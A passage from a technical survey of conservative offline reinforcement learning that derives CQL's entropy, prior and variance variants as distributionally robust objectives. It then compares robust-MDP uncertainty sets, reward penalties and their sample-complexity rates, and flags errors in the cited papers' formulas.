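Using the entropy of $\mu$ as the regulariser is almost the same thing. With $A$ actions, the entropy equals $\log A$ minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so the adversary plays $\mu^\star(a) \propto e^{Q(a)}$ and the maximum is $\log \sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. This "log-sum-exp" is a smooth stand-in for the largest value. For values of 1 and 3 it is about 3.13, and the adversary puts 88 per cent of its weight on the second action. The resulting method is CQL($\mathcal{H}$), with the penalty

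$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)\right].$$

The other version that Kumar and colleagues tested, CQL($\rho$), uses the learner's previous policy as its prior. The $\rho$ in its name denotes this prior, not the radius $\rho$ of a ball.

The derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to $Q(a)$ is $\mu^\star(a)$. The tabular update therefore keeps the form $y - \alpha(\mu^\star/\beta - 1)$, but $\mu^\star$ now depends on the new values, so we have to solve for both together. With $\beta = (0.8, 0.2)$ again, $\alpha = 1$ and a target of 1 for both actions, the solution is about 1.15 for the common action and 0.40 for the rare one, and the adversary's weights are 0.68 and 0.32. The weights would be equal if the values were equal, but training lowers the rare action's value, which moves weight towards the common action.

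As $\alpha$ grows, the adversary's distribution moves closer to $\beta$. The penalty in CQL($\mathcal{H}$) equals $\alpha$ times the average of $-\log \mu^\star(a)$ over the recorded actions, so it measures how poorly a policy proportional to $e^{Q}$ predicts those actions. In the example, a very large $\alpha$ pushes the gap between the two values towards $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, whatever the targets are. The values then reflect how often the behaviour policy took each action and contain almost no information about reward.

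### Signs and constants

The printed formulas contain some slips that matter to anyone who implements them. Kumar and colleagues place $\mathcal{R}(\mu)$ outside the bracket that $\alpha$ multiplies. Taken literally, this means the adversary's distribution is $\mu(a) \propto e^{\alpha Q(a)}$, and CQL($\mathcal{H}$) follows only if $\alpha$ multiplies the regulariser too, as in the version above. If two actions have values 1 and 2, and $\alpha = 5$, the fixed penalty weight they tried on simulated locomotion and maze tasks, the adversary would put 99 per cent of its probability on the higher-valued action instead of 73 per cent.

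Their main text gives the KL regulariser a minus sign, while the appendix gives it a plus. The minus is correct, and *ACL-QL* (2024) uses it when restating the method. A plus would reward the adversary for moving away from the prior. The adversary would then put all its weight on the action with the highest $Q(a) - \log p(a)$, and the exponential formula would no longer solve the problem.

For CQL($\rho$), the appendix also replaces $\log Z$ with the average of $Q$ under $\mu^\star$, "modulo some normalization terms". The two expressions differ by $\mathrm{KL}(\mu^\star \,\|\, p)$, which changes with $Q$, so they have the same gradient only if the learner holds $\mu^\star$ fixed when it differentiates.

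The choice of prior affected the experimental results considerably. CQL($\mathcal{H}$) earned higher returns than CQL($\rho$) on all three locomotion datasets used to compare them, including 7,235 against 3,996 on one. In a medium-sized maze it scored 61.2 against 4.6. CQL($\rho$) did better on a pen-handling task with a simulated robotic hand, where the data came from human demonstrations, scoring 55.8 against 37.5. When actions are continuous, the learner has to estimate the log-sum-exp from a few sampled actions (ten uniform and ten from the current policy). Kumar and colleagues attribute CQL($\rho$)'s better result on the pen task to the noise in this estimate when actions have many dimensions.

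### From a ball of action distributions to CQL(var)

A third variant, CQL(var), replaces the regulariser with a hard limit. The adversary may choose any action distribution within a given divergence of a reference distribution $\hat P(a \mid s)$ without penalty, but none outside that range. This is the adversary of DRO, with the actions in one state as the outcomes and their Q-values as the losses.

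The derivation applies Duchi and Namkoong's upper bound on the worst-case mean to the values $Q(s,\cdot)$, with $\hat P$ as the centre of the ball. The sample size becomes $n(s)$, the number of times the dataset visits state $s$. With $\rho$ for the constant that Kumar and colleagues call $\delta$, the bound is

$$\max_{\mu\,:\,D(\mu,\hat P)\le \rho/n(s)} \sum_a \mu(a)Q(s,a)\ \le\ \sum_a \hat P(a \mid s)Q(s,a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(Q(s,\cdot))}{n(s)}}.$$

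The notation in the appendix leaves the divergence $D$ open, but the inequality with this constant belongs to the chi-squared divergence with the factor of one half. For the KL divergence it holds only approximately and can fail. The last step puts the right-hand side into the CQL objective in place of the adversary's maximum and subtracts the average under $\beta$ as before. This turns the penalty into

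$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(Q(s,\cdot))}{n(s)}} + \sum_a \hat P(a \mid s)Q(s,a) - \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)Q(s,a)\right].$$

The printed objective omits the factor $2\rho$. A user can't restore it by adjusting $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ also multiplies the difference between the two averages. The printed version therefore corresponds to a fixed $\rho$ of one half.

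Kumar and colleagues suggest making $\hat P$ either uniform over the actions or proportional to the inverse of each action's frequency in the data. For $\beta = (0.8, 0.2)$ the inverse frequencies are 1.25 and 5, which normalise to $\hat P = (0.2, 0.8)$, the same distribution as $\mu$ in the first example. The inverse is undefined for actions missing from the dataset, so the inverse-frequency choice needs some correction for them.

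The ball is centred on the uniform distribution, which gives every action some weight, so the adversary can pick unrecorded actions. It couldn't if the ball were centred on the behaviour policy, because no distribution in a chi-squared ball gives weight to an action that has none at the centre. The two averages in the penalty would also cancel.

The centre of the set also accounts for most of the penalty. Suppose a state has 100 visits, the common action has value 1, the rare one has value 3, and $\rho = 1/2$. The average value under $\beta$ is 1.4.

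| | Uniform centre | Inverse-frequency centre |
|---|---|---|
| Average value under $\hat P$ | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Excess over the average under $\beta$ | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Standard-deviation term | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Penalty, divided by $\alpha$ | 0.70 | 1.28 |

When the set is centred on the uniform distribution, the standard-deviation term exceeds the difference between the averages only if the state appears once or twice in the dataset. The term shrinks to zero as the number of visits grows, so CQL(var) becomes the original objective with $\mu$ fixed at $\hat P$.

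The adversary behind the standard-deviation term chooses

$$\mu^\star(a) = \hat P(a)\left(1 + \frac{Q(a) - \bar Q}{\sqrt{n(s)}\;\sigma}\right),$$

where $\bar Q$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values under $\hat P$, and $\rho$ is again one half. In the example with the uniform centre this gives weights of 0.45 and 0.55. The tabular update is once more $y - \alpha(\mu^\star/\beta - 1)$, provided the values are not all equal. Within the CQL family, then, the variants differ only in the action distribution whose value they lower.

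### What the set protects against

In every variant, the adversary picks the actions with the highest estimated values, and training then lowers those values. The worst case is a maximum, as it is for losses, because the danger is an estimate that is too high.

Write $G$ for the largest excess that the adversary can find, $\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{U}} \sum_a (\mu(a) - \beta(a))\,Q(a)$. No distribution in the set can then have an average estimated value more than $G$ above that of the behaviour policy. Turning this into a limit on overestimation takes one more assumption, namely that the learner doesn't overrate the behaviour policy itself, which is plausible because the data came from that policy. If $Q^\pi$ denotes the true values, then for every $\mu$ in the set

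$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,(Q(a) - Q^{\pi}(a)) \le G + \sum_a (\beta(a) - \mu(a))\,Q^{\pi}(a).$$

The overestimate is at most $G$ plus the amount by which $\mu$ is truly worse than $\beta$. Lowering $G$ during training tightens this limit for every distribution in the set, whichever one the next policy resembles. This is the strongest reason for regarding CQL as a form of DRO over actions.

However, the set has to contain the policies that the learner might adopt, and the ball in CQL(var) is small. In the example with 100 visits, the adversary can raise the weight of the second action from 0.50 to only 0.55. A policy that always takes the second action lies outside the ball once the state has more than one visit, and a learner that maximises its values tends towards such policies.

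CQL($\mathcal{H}$) has no such gap. Since the log-sum-exp is a maximum over all distributions, the average value under any $\mu$ is at most the log-sum-exp minus the entropy of $\mu$. For a policy that always takes one action, the entropy is zero and the bound is the log-sum-exp itself. CQL($\mathcal{H}$) also has a description in terms of a ball, because its adversary $\mu^\star$ achieves the highest average value among all distributions no further from uniform than $\mu^\star$ itself. For values of 1 and 3, the radius of that ball is 0.33 in KL divergence. It grows as the values move further apart, whereas the radius in CQL(var) depends only on the number of visits. CQL(var), the variant with the explicit link to DRO, therefore protects against fewer policies than CQL($\mathcal{H}$), which Kumar and colleagues mainly used.

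Kumar et al. claim the connection with DRO only for CQL(var). They distinguish CQL from robust MDPs, which they describe as a popular abstraction for offline learning that tends to be highly conservative. They expect CQL to be less conservative because it doesn't underestimate the value of every action.

Kumar and colleagues report no experiment with CQL(var), and later work seems not to have tested it either. The CQL experiments in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) varied settings such as the number of sampled actions, the learning rate and the activation function. The CQL implementation details listed for the code library CORL include importance sampling and automatic tuning of $\alpha$, but no variance term. The documentation of another library, DI-engine, describes the entropy and previous-policy variants. *Offline Policy Optimization in RL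 with Variance Regularizaton* (2022) penalises a variance, but it applies the penalty to the distribution of visited states, treats the method as orthogonal to CQL and leaves CQL out of its comparisons.

### An earlier adversary that lowers the policy's value

A year before CQL, Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, had already given an adversary control of action probabilities. Their learner works online and should avoid dangerous mistakes while it explores. The centre of their ball is the policy $\pi$ under evaluation, and the adversary may use any policy $\tilde\pi$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)) \le \epsilon(s)$ in every state. It picks the one with the lowest value, which has the form

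$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{-Q(s,a)/\lambda(s)},$$

where a one-dimensional minimisation in each state finds the $\lambda(s)$ that matches the radius. When $\lambda$ is large, the worst-case value is approximately the mean minus $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/2\lambda$. Substituting the best $\lambda$ for a given radius turns this into the mean minus $\sqrt{2\epsilon\,\mathrm{Var}(Q)}$, the same expansion as Duchi and Namkoong's with the sign for returns.

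This adversary shifts probability in the opposite direction to the one in CQL. Suppose the values are again 1 and 3, the policy takes each action half the time, and the radius is 0.005. The adversary shifts the probabilities to about 0.55 and 0.45, which lowers the value of the state from 2 to about 1.9. That lower value enters the targets of earlier states, but the two actions in this state keep their values, so the second still ranks higher. In a single-state problem, such as the two-action example with one lucky draw, the method would leave the mistaken choice unchanged, whereas CQL can reverse it because it lowers the value of the suspicious action itself.

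Smirnova and colleagues set the radius to $C\,n_t(s)^{-\eta}$, where $n_t(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$ up to iteration $t$, and $C$ and $\eta$ are positive constants. They prove that the lowered values stay below those from exact evaluation and that the scheme converges to the optimal policy as data accumulates. In the theorem, the radius is zero in states with fewer than $t/S$ visits, where $S$ is the number of states, so the least visited states get no protection.

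The theorem also concerns greedy policies. A KL ball around a policy that always takes the same action contains only that policy, so the adversary has nothing to choose. The method therefore has an effect only when the policy randomises between actions of different value, as it does in the version with an entropy bonus. For such policies the stated convergence rate looks too fast. That rate requires the error in the values to be proportional to the radius, but the proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which gives a bound proportional to the square root of the radius. For $\eta = 1/2$, the error bound after $N$ iterations is then of order $N^{-1/4}$, not $N^{-1/2}$.

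The experiments compared the method with soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, on two simulated walking robots. Across 100 test runs of the final policies, the standard deviation of the return was 76 per cent lower on one robot and 78 per cent lower on the other, with no statistically significant change in the average return. The experiments did not test learning from a fixed dataset.

### DROMO

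*DROMO* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2021) adds nearly the same standard-deviation term as CQL(var) to COMBO, a relative of CQL that also learns a model of the environment. COMBO lowers the values of state-action pairs that the model generates and raises those of recorded pairs. In DROMO the standard-deviation term has its own weight, which can absorb the constant missing from CQL(var). The ball is centred on a mixture of the behaviour policy and the learned policy. Liu and colleagues want the term to penalise actions that appear in neither the dataset nor the model's output, but the distributions in a chi-squared ball can give such actions probability only if the mixture already does.

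Liu and colleagues state in their two main theorems that, for a sufficiently large weight on the COMBO term, the learned values are lower bounds on the true ones, and the estimated gap between recorded and generated pairs is larger than the true gap. The argument for the lower bound depends on a tabular update that looks mistaken. The standard-deviation term in this update multiplies each value by a factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks it towards zero, whereas a penalty on the standard deviation should pull the values of different actions towards each other. If every action in a state has a target of 10 and the COMBO term is zero, the objective is lowest when all the values are 10 and their standard deviation is zero, but the printed factor would set the values to 0. The factor also raises negative values, so the results need not be lower bounds when the values are negative. Liu and colleagues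 acknowledge that their bound is looser than COMBO's, and they left experiments to future work.

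## The penalty as protection against a set of environments

The adversary in CQL chooses among actions, but in another group of methods it chooses the environment's transition probabilities. A dataset determines these probabilities only up to sampling error, so many environments could have produced it. A learner that maximises its worst-case return over those environments is solving a robust MDP whose uncertainty set comes from the data. Its value estimates are low where data is scarce, because less data leaves more plausible environments for the adversary to choose from.

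In *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xiong and Zou (2023) develop this approach for problems with finitely many states and actions. They argue that the learner is uncertain about transitions, so it should model that uncertainty directly rather than subtract penalties from rewards.

### The robust Bellman backup

Let $\hat P_{s,a}$ be the observed distribution of next states after action $a$ in state $s$, let $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ be a set of distributions around it, and write $V(s') = \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The robust Bellman backup is

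$$(\mathcal{T}_{\mathcal{U}}\,Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s').$$

The robust backup replaces the expectation in the ordinary backup with the lowest expectation that the set allows. If each value $V(s')$ changes by at most some amount, every expectation changes by at most that amount, and so does the lowest one. The robust backup therefore multiplies the largest gap between two Q-function estimates by at most $\gamma$, and repeating it converges to a single Q-function. With a rectangular set, this Q-function gives the best achievable worst-case return from every state and action.

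Rectangular sets are tractable because the worst distributions for each state-action pair always combine into an environment in the set, so the learner can solve one small problem per pair. For total variation and chi-squared sets, each problem takes time of order $S\log S$, where $S$ is the number of states, which is about as long as sorting the next states by value. Grand-Clément relates robust problems with rectangular sets to stochastic games with perfect information, in which the adversary sees the learner's action before it picks the next-state distribution.

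Some sets limit the adversary only on average. The set that Uehara and Sun proposed in 2021 contains every environment for which

$$\sum_{s,a} \hat d(s,a)\, D(P_{s,a}, \hat P_{s,a}) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\hat d(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the dataset and $D$ is a squared distance. To see the difficulty, suppose that two pairs each make up half the data and that the adversary may shift 0.1 of the probability on average. It can shift 0.1 in both, or 0.2 in one and nothing in the other. The more damaging split depends on how often the policy reaches each pair, which in turn depends on the transitions that the adversary is choosing. A backup at a single pair can't settle this, and Wang and colleagues note that solving a robust MDP with such a set can be NP-hard. RAMBO, a method that Rigter and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model of the environment to lower the policy's value, but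 it has no guarantee of finding the worst case.

### A confidence bound from a chi-squared ball

Wang and colleagues' main set is a chi-squared ball for each pair, with a radius that shrinks as the number of observations $N(s,a)$ grows:

$$\mathcal{U}_{s,a} = \left\{p : \chi^2(p \,\|\, \hat P_{s,a}) \le \frac{c}{N(s,a)}\right\}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ has no factor of one half, so $c$ equals $2\rho$ in Duchi and Namkoong's notation. Their calculation applies with the next states as outcomes and the values $V(s')$ as returns. If $\bar V$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $V$ under $\hat P_{s,a}$, the backup becomes

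$$(\mathcal{T}_{\mathcal{U}}\,Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\left(\bar V - \sqrt{c}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}\right).$$

The term in brackets is the estimated next-state value minus $\sqrt{c}$ standard errors, which has the form of a variance-based lower confidence bound. The formula is exact if the highest next-state value is at most $\sigma\sqrt{N(s,a)/c}$ above the mean. If it is higher, the exact worst case is found by capping all next-state values at some level before computing the mean and standard deviation, with the level chosen to make the result as large as possible.

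Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an action with reward 1 occurs 100 times in the data. Eighty of the transitions led to a state worth 10 and twenty to a state worth 0, so the mean next-state value is 8 and the standard deviation is 4. With $c = 4$, the radius is 0.04 and the margin is $2 \times 4/10 = 0.8$. The adversary lowers the probability of the good state from 0.80 to 0.72, which reduces the expected next-state value to 7.2 and the backup from 8.2 to $1 + 0.9 \times 7.2 = 7.48$. With only five observations in the same proportions, the adversary could lower the probability to 0.44, and the backup would be 4.98.

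The constant in Wang and colleagues' theorem is much larger than 4. It is $c = 48\log\frac{4SAN}{(1-\gamma)\delta}$, where $A$ is the number of actions, $N$ is the size of the dataset and $\delta$ sets the tolerated chance of failure. For 16 states, 4 actions, 10,000 transitions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, $c$ is about 929. With this constant and 100 observations, the adversary could send the learner to the bad state with certainty, and the backup would give 1.

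At the other extreme, the ball gives no protection against a single lucky observation. If an action occurs once in the data and led to the good state, the standard deviation is zero and the ball contains only its centre, whatever $c$ is. With the same reward, the backup gives 10, so the learner prefers this action to the one with 100 observations. Maurer and Pontil's bound covers this case with an extra term of order $1/n$, which remains when the sample variance is zero. A chi-squared ball around the observed frequencies has no such term, so its worst case is a reliable lower bound only when every relevant action has enough observations.

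### Penalties subtracted from the reward

Most theoretical work on conservative offline learning uses no set. Jin and colleagues (2021), Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) and Gen Li, Laixi Shi and colleagues (2022) subtract a margin $b(s,a)$ from the reward and then use the estimated transitions as they stand:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P_{s,a}(s')\,V(s').$$

Any robust backup whose uncertainty set contains the estimated transitions can be written as the ordinary backup under those transitions minus a penalty. Wang and colleagues show that this penalty is $\gamma$ times the difference between the mean next-state value under the estimated transitions and the lowest mean next-state value under any transitions in the set.

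The reverse doesn't hold for every margin. Suppose every state an action could lead to is worth 10. Every distribution over those states has an expected value of 10, so the robust backup subtracts nothing. A margin that depends only on the number of observations still lowers the value, possibly below anything that an environment with the stated reward could produce. An adversary could produce that reduction only if it could change the reward as well as the transition probabilities.

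A margin also has less to cover than a set that must contain the true environment. It needs to allow for the error in one number, the expected next-state value. For values between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality puts that error below about 1.4 with 95 per cent probability after 100 observations, however many states there are. A set that contains the true distribution has to allow for errors in all $S$ probabilities together. Wang and colleagues' first set is a total variation ball of this kind, with radius

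$$\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{S\log(SA/\delta)}{8N(s,a)}}\right\}.$$

With 100 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.1$, the radius after 100 observations is 1. The ball therefore contains every distribution, so the worst case is the lowest value of any state.

The larger set simplifies the proof because, once it contains the true distribution, it bounds the expectation of every value function, including one that the learner computes from the same data. The Hoeffding figure of 1.4 applies only to a value function fixed in advance. A penalty method's $V$ depends on the transitions used to estimate $\hat P$, so the method needs a further argument.

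### How much data the methods need

When the set contains the true environment, the argument for lower confidence bounds applies to whole policies. The loss depends only on how far the set makes the learner underrate a good policy $\pi^\star$, so single-policy coverage is enough. For their total variation ball, Wang and colleagues find that a loss of at most $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $S^2C/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ transitions, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of $\pi^\star$. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that any method needs at least roughly $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ transitions in the worst case. With 100 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first expression is 10,000 times the second.

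The chi-squared ball closes this gap because Wang and colleagues no longer require it to contain the true environment, only to bring the expected next-state value low enough. This removes one factor of $S$. Accounting for the variance removes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. A Hoeffding-type analysis allows for next-state values to differ at every step by the maximum possible amount, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Along a trajectory, however, the discounted variances of successive next-state values add up to at most the variance of the whole return, which cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

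*Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) analyses four rectangular sets, based on total variation, Wasserstein distance, KL divergence and chi-squared divergence. Each set is large enough to contain the true transitions with high probability and requires on the order of $S^2C/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ samples.

The KL and chi-squared sets require a different centre, because a ball around the raw frequencies excludes any environment in which an unobserved next state is possible. Panaganti and colleagues therefore add a small pseudo-count to every next state before they compute the frequencies. Their chi-squared radius is of order $S/N(s,a)$, which makes their margin wider than that of Wang and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt S$, up to constants and logarithms. For the Wasserstein set, Panaganti and colleagues define the distance between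 any two different states as 1, which makes the Wasserstein distance equal to the total variation distance.

The table gives orders of magnitude, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The rates for the penalty methods and for Uehara and Sun are those that Panaganti and colleagues report.

| Method | Form of caution | Transitions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | – | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ |
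| Rashidinejad and colleagues | Margin on the reward | $SC/((1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2)$ |
| Gen Li and colleagues | Variance-based margin on the reward | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ |
| Uehara and Sun | Set limited on average | $S^2AC/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ |
| Panaganti and colleagues | Four rectangular sets | $S^2C/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ |
| Wang and colleagues | Total variation ball | $S^2C/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ |
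| Wang and colleagues | Chi-squared ball | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$, for large datasets |

Wang and colleagues, like Gen Li and colleagues, use a slightly smaller coverage coefficient, which counts any visit frequency above $1/S$ as $1/S$. The table in Panaganti and colleagues' paper gives the lower bound with $C-1$ in place of $C$. This difference matters when $C$ is close to 1, because the data then comes almost entirely from the good policy and the learner can copy it.

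Wang and colleagues' optimal rate applies only when the dataset exceeds a threshold of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,S\,C\,\mu_{\min}^2},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest pair that the data distribution can produce. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 16 states, $C = 2$ and a rarest pair that makes up one transition in 10,000, this is about 31 million transitions. The rarest pair counts even if $\pi^\star$ never visits it. A few unusual actions in the dataset can therefore raise the requirement a great deal while hardly affecting the coverage of $\pi^\star$.

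The lucky observation shows why this set needs some condition on rare pairs. If a poor action is likely to appear only once in the dataset, there is a fair chance that the one observation makes it look better than it is, and the ball does not correct this. Wang and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. They first concede, correctly, that the robust value may not be a conservative estimate of the true one, but later describe it as remaining pessimistic. Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods can reach the optimal rate offline even when data is very scarce, so the threshold comes from this set and its analysis, not from the problem.

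Wang and colleagues also describe the chi-squared ball as a subset of their total variation ball. With the printed constants, this can fail when there are 96 or fewer states, and their experiments used problems with 30 and 16. In those experiments, the robust method and Gen Li and colleagues' penalty found the best policy from similar amounts of data. Planning with the estimated transitions alone took much longer and sometimes settled on a worse policy.

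For larger state spaces, Panaganti and colleagues extend the approach to linear MDPs, in which every next-state distribution is a combination of $d$ unknown components with known weights. The adversary chooses each component separately, so the problem keeps a form of rectangularity. Jin and colleagues designed their penalty method for the same setting. For one class of linear MDPs, the robust method's error bound is smaller than theirs by a factor of $\sqrt d$, so it needs $d$ times less data. In general, the two results rely on different coverage conditions.

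### An error in the Hoeffding step

An earlier version of Wang and colleagues' paper gave a better rate for the total variation ball, with $S$ instead of $S^2$. Panaganti and colleagues traced the difference to a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality. The earlier version applied the inequality, which bounds the error in the average of a single random number, to the distance between two distributions.

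The two errors can differ widely. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 next states with equal probability, and the dataset contains that action 100 times. At a 95 per cent confidence level, Hoeffding's inequality would give a radius of about 0.14. But on average about 37 of the 100 states never appear in the sample, and the expected total variation distance between the observed and true distributions is about 0.37, so the true distribution would almost always lie outside the ball.

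The later, peer-reviewed version of Wang and colleagues' paper includes the missing factor in the radius and gives the rate with $S^2$, which matches Panaganti and colleagues' result. Its main text does not mention the earlier error, and a formula in the appendix still gives the old rate directly below a bound that implies the new one. The chi-squared result uses Bernstein's inequality and doesn't depend on the corrected step.

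### The least conservative estimate

A sample complexity of the right order does not determine how large the set should be. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) answers this question for the long-run average reward instead of the discounted return, using a single trajectory of $T$ steps from an unknown behaviour policy. An estimate of a policy's reward disappoints if the true reward is lower. Li and colleagues look for the highest estimate whose probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as $e^{-\rho T}$.

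The answer is a worst case over a relative-entropy set. The adversary may choose both the environment and the behaviour policy that generated the data, but the choice of behaviour policy has no effect on the reward of the policy under evaluation. The adversary therefore does best to match the observed action frequencies and spend its whole allowance on the transitions. The constraint then reduces to

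$$\sum_{s,a} \hat d(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_{s,a}\,\|\,P_{s,a}) \le \rho.$$

The left side multiplied by $T$ is the difference in log-likelihood between the best-fitting transitions and the candidate $P$. The set therefore contains the environments that fit the data almost as well as the best one, which is a natural meaning of "plausible". The observed distribution is the first argument of this divergence but the second in the KL set of Panaganti and colleagues. With this order, the set can include environments with next states that never appear in the data, and it needs no pseudo-counts.

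The theory of large deviations, which describes how fast the probabilities of rare events fall, explains why no estimate can be higher. Suppose an estimator gave a higher figure than this worst case for some dataset. The set would then contain an environment whose true reward is below that figure and whose distance $D$ from the observed frequencies is slightly less than $\rho$. This environment produces data resembling the dataset with a probability of about $e^{-DT}$, so the estimator would disappoint there more often than the requirement allows.

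One limitation of the result is that a fixed $\rho$ gives a set that never shrinks, so in general the estimate stays below the true reward however much data arrives. Bennouna and Van Parys (2021), whose work Li and colleagues discuss, studied other rates of decay for decisions without successive states. They found that when the probability of disappointment is allowed to fall more slowly than exponentially, the best estimate is the sample average with a variance-based correction. The standard-deviation penalty is therefore also optimal in that setting, but under a weaker safety requirement.

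Second, the finite-sample version of the guarantee requires a lot of data. Its term $(SA)^2\log(T+1)/T$ is still 0.057 after a million steps with 16 states and 4 actions, and the bound is vacuous unless $\rho$ is larger than that. Third, the set limits the adversary only on average, so the robust MDP is generally NP-hard. Li and colleagues solve it with a randomised search that worked in their experiments, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Using a rectangular set instead allows an efficient algorithm but loses this form of optimality.

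### Backups restricted to recorded actions

Many practical methods neither build a set nor count observations. They avoid unrecorded actions by leaving them out of the maximum in the backup:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in D} Q(s',a').$$

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) proves that this rule also solves a robust MDP. In Proposition 1, every environment in the set matches the observed rewards and transitions for recorded state-action pairs. Unrecorded pairs lead to an artificial absorbing state. The adversary controls only the rewards of unrecorded pairs and of the absorbing state, and can give them any distribution between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$.

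In the worst case, the adversary gives an unrecorded action the reward $-r_{\max}$ immediately and at every later step. The action's value is therefore $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, or $-100$ for $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. No return can be lower, so the maximum over all actions equals the maximum over recorded actions. The proof requires every recorded next state to have a recorded action, unless the episode ends there.

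The proposition is correct, but the adversary's best choice is the same for every policy, so a single environment with a reward of $-r_{\max}$ for unrecorded pairs would produce the same Q-function. The restricted backup protects against missing actions but not against sampling error when data on recorded actions are scarce. Every environment in the set gives a recorded action exactly its observed reward and transition, even if the action occurs only once in the data, so a single lucky observation counts as much as an average over a thousand.

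Ni and colleagues name four methods that use this principle: BCQ, BEAR, EMaQ and IQL. CQL is not among them, and its tabular update doesn't fit the principle. The update also changes the values of recorded actions, and it raises an action's value above its target when the behaviour policy takes that action more often than the adversary does. In the two-action example of the previous section, the common action's value rose by $0.75\alpha$. The worst case over a set that contains the estimated environment cannot exceed the value in that environment, so no such set reproduces CQL's individual Q-values. Kumar and colleagues also distinguished CQL from robust MDPs.

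### Charging the adversary for changes

A robust MDP normally has a hard limit on how far the environment may move. Ni and colleagues also describe a soft version, following Zhang, Hu and Li (2024), in which the adversary may choose any next-state distribution but pays for the change. If $P^\star$ is the true distribution after a given action and $\lambda$ is the price per unit of KL divergence, the adversary's problem in one backup is

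$$\min_p\left\{\sum_{s'} p(s')V(s') + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,P^\star)\right\} = -\lambda\log\sum_{s'}P^\star(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda} \approx \bar V - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda},$$

where $\bar V$ and $\sigma^2$ are now the mean and variance under $P^\star$. The algebra is the same as for CQL's KL regulariser, with next states in place of actions and the sign reversed.

If the true probabilities in the worked backup are 0.8 and 0.2 and $\lambda = 10$, the approximate next-state value is 7.2 and the exact value is 7.05. Doubling $\lambda$ reduces the approximation error to about a quarter, from 0.154 to 0.040. An error of order $1/\lambda^2$ would shrink this way, although the paper prints $1/\lambda^3$.

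The approximation with $\lambda = 10$ matches the chi-squared ball with $c = 4$ only for these particular numbers. If all values doubled, the ball's margin would double, but the soft penalty would quadruple. To reproduce the ball's margin in general, $\lambda$ would have to equal $\sigma\sqrt{N(s,a)}/(2\sqrt c)$, which grows with the amount of data and differs between state-action pairs. Ni and colleagues also start from a hard constraint that averages the divergence over the states the policy visits. The set therefore changes with the policy, so no single set accounts for the lowered values of all policies.

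Ni and colleagues use the soft version to interpret methods such as MOPO, which trains several models of the environment and subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty measure from the rewards. However, the variance in the derivation is that of the true environment. An action that leads to values of 10 and 0 with equal probability has a variance of 25 even if the learner knows those probabilities exactly. With $\lambda$ fixed at 10, the penalty stays at 1.25 however much data arrives, so it reflects aversion to risk instead of protecting against ignorance. As a practical substitute, Ni and colleagues propose the variance across an ensemble of learned models. This mixes the randomness with uncertainty about the environment, as they acknowledge, and more data reduces only the uncertainty.

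## The penalty as protection against a set of reward functions

An adversary can also change only the rewards, leaving actions and transitions as recorded. A set of reward functions fits CQL more closely than a set of environments does. When CQL lowers values under the learned policy ($\mu = \pi$), a single set of reward functions reproduces the lowered value of every policy in every state, but not the individual Q-values.

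### What conservative Q-learning maximises

In each round, CQL subtracts $\alpha(\pi(a \mid s)/\beta(a \mid s) - 1)$ from the target for an action. This deduction depends only on the state, the action and the policy, so it has the same effect as a change in reward. Repeating the update evaluates $\pi$ with the changed reward in the empirical environment $\hat M$, whose rewards and transition probabilities are the averages and frequencies in the dataset. Kumar and colleagues conclude in their Theorem 3.5 that the policy with the highest learned value maximises

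$$J(\pi, \hat M) - \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)\right],$$

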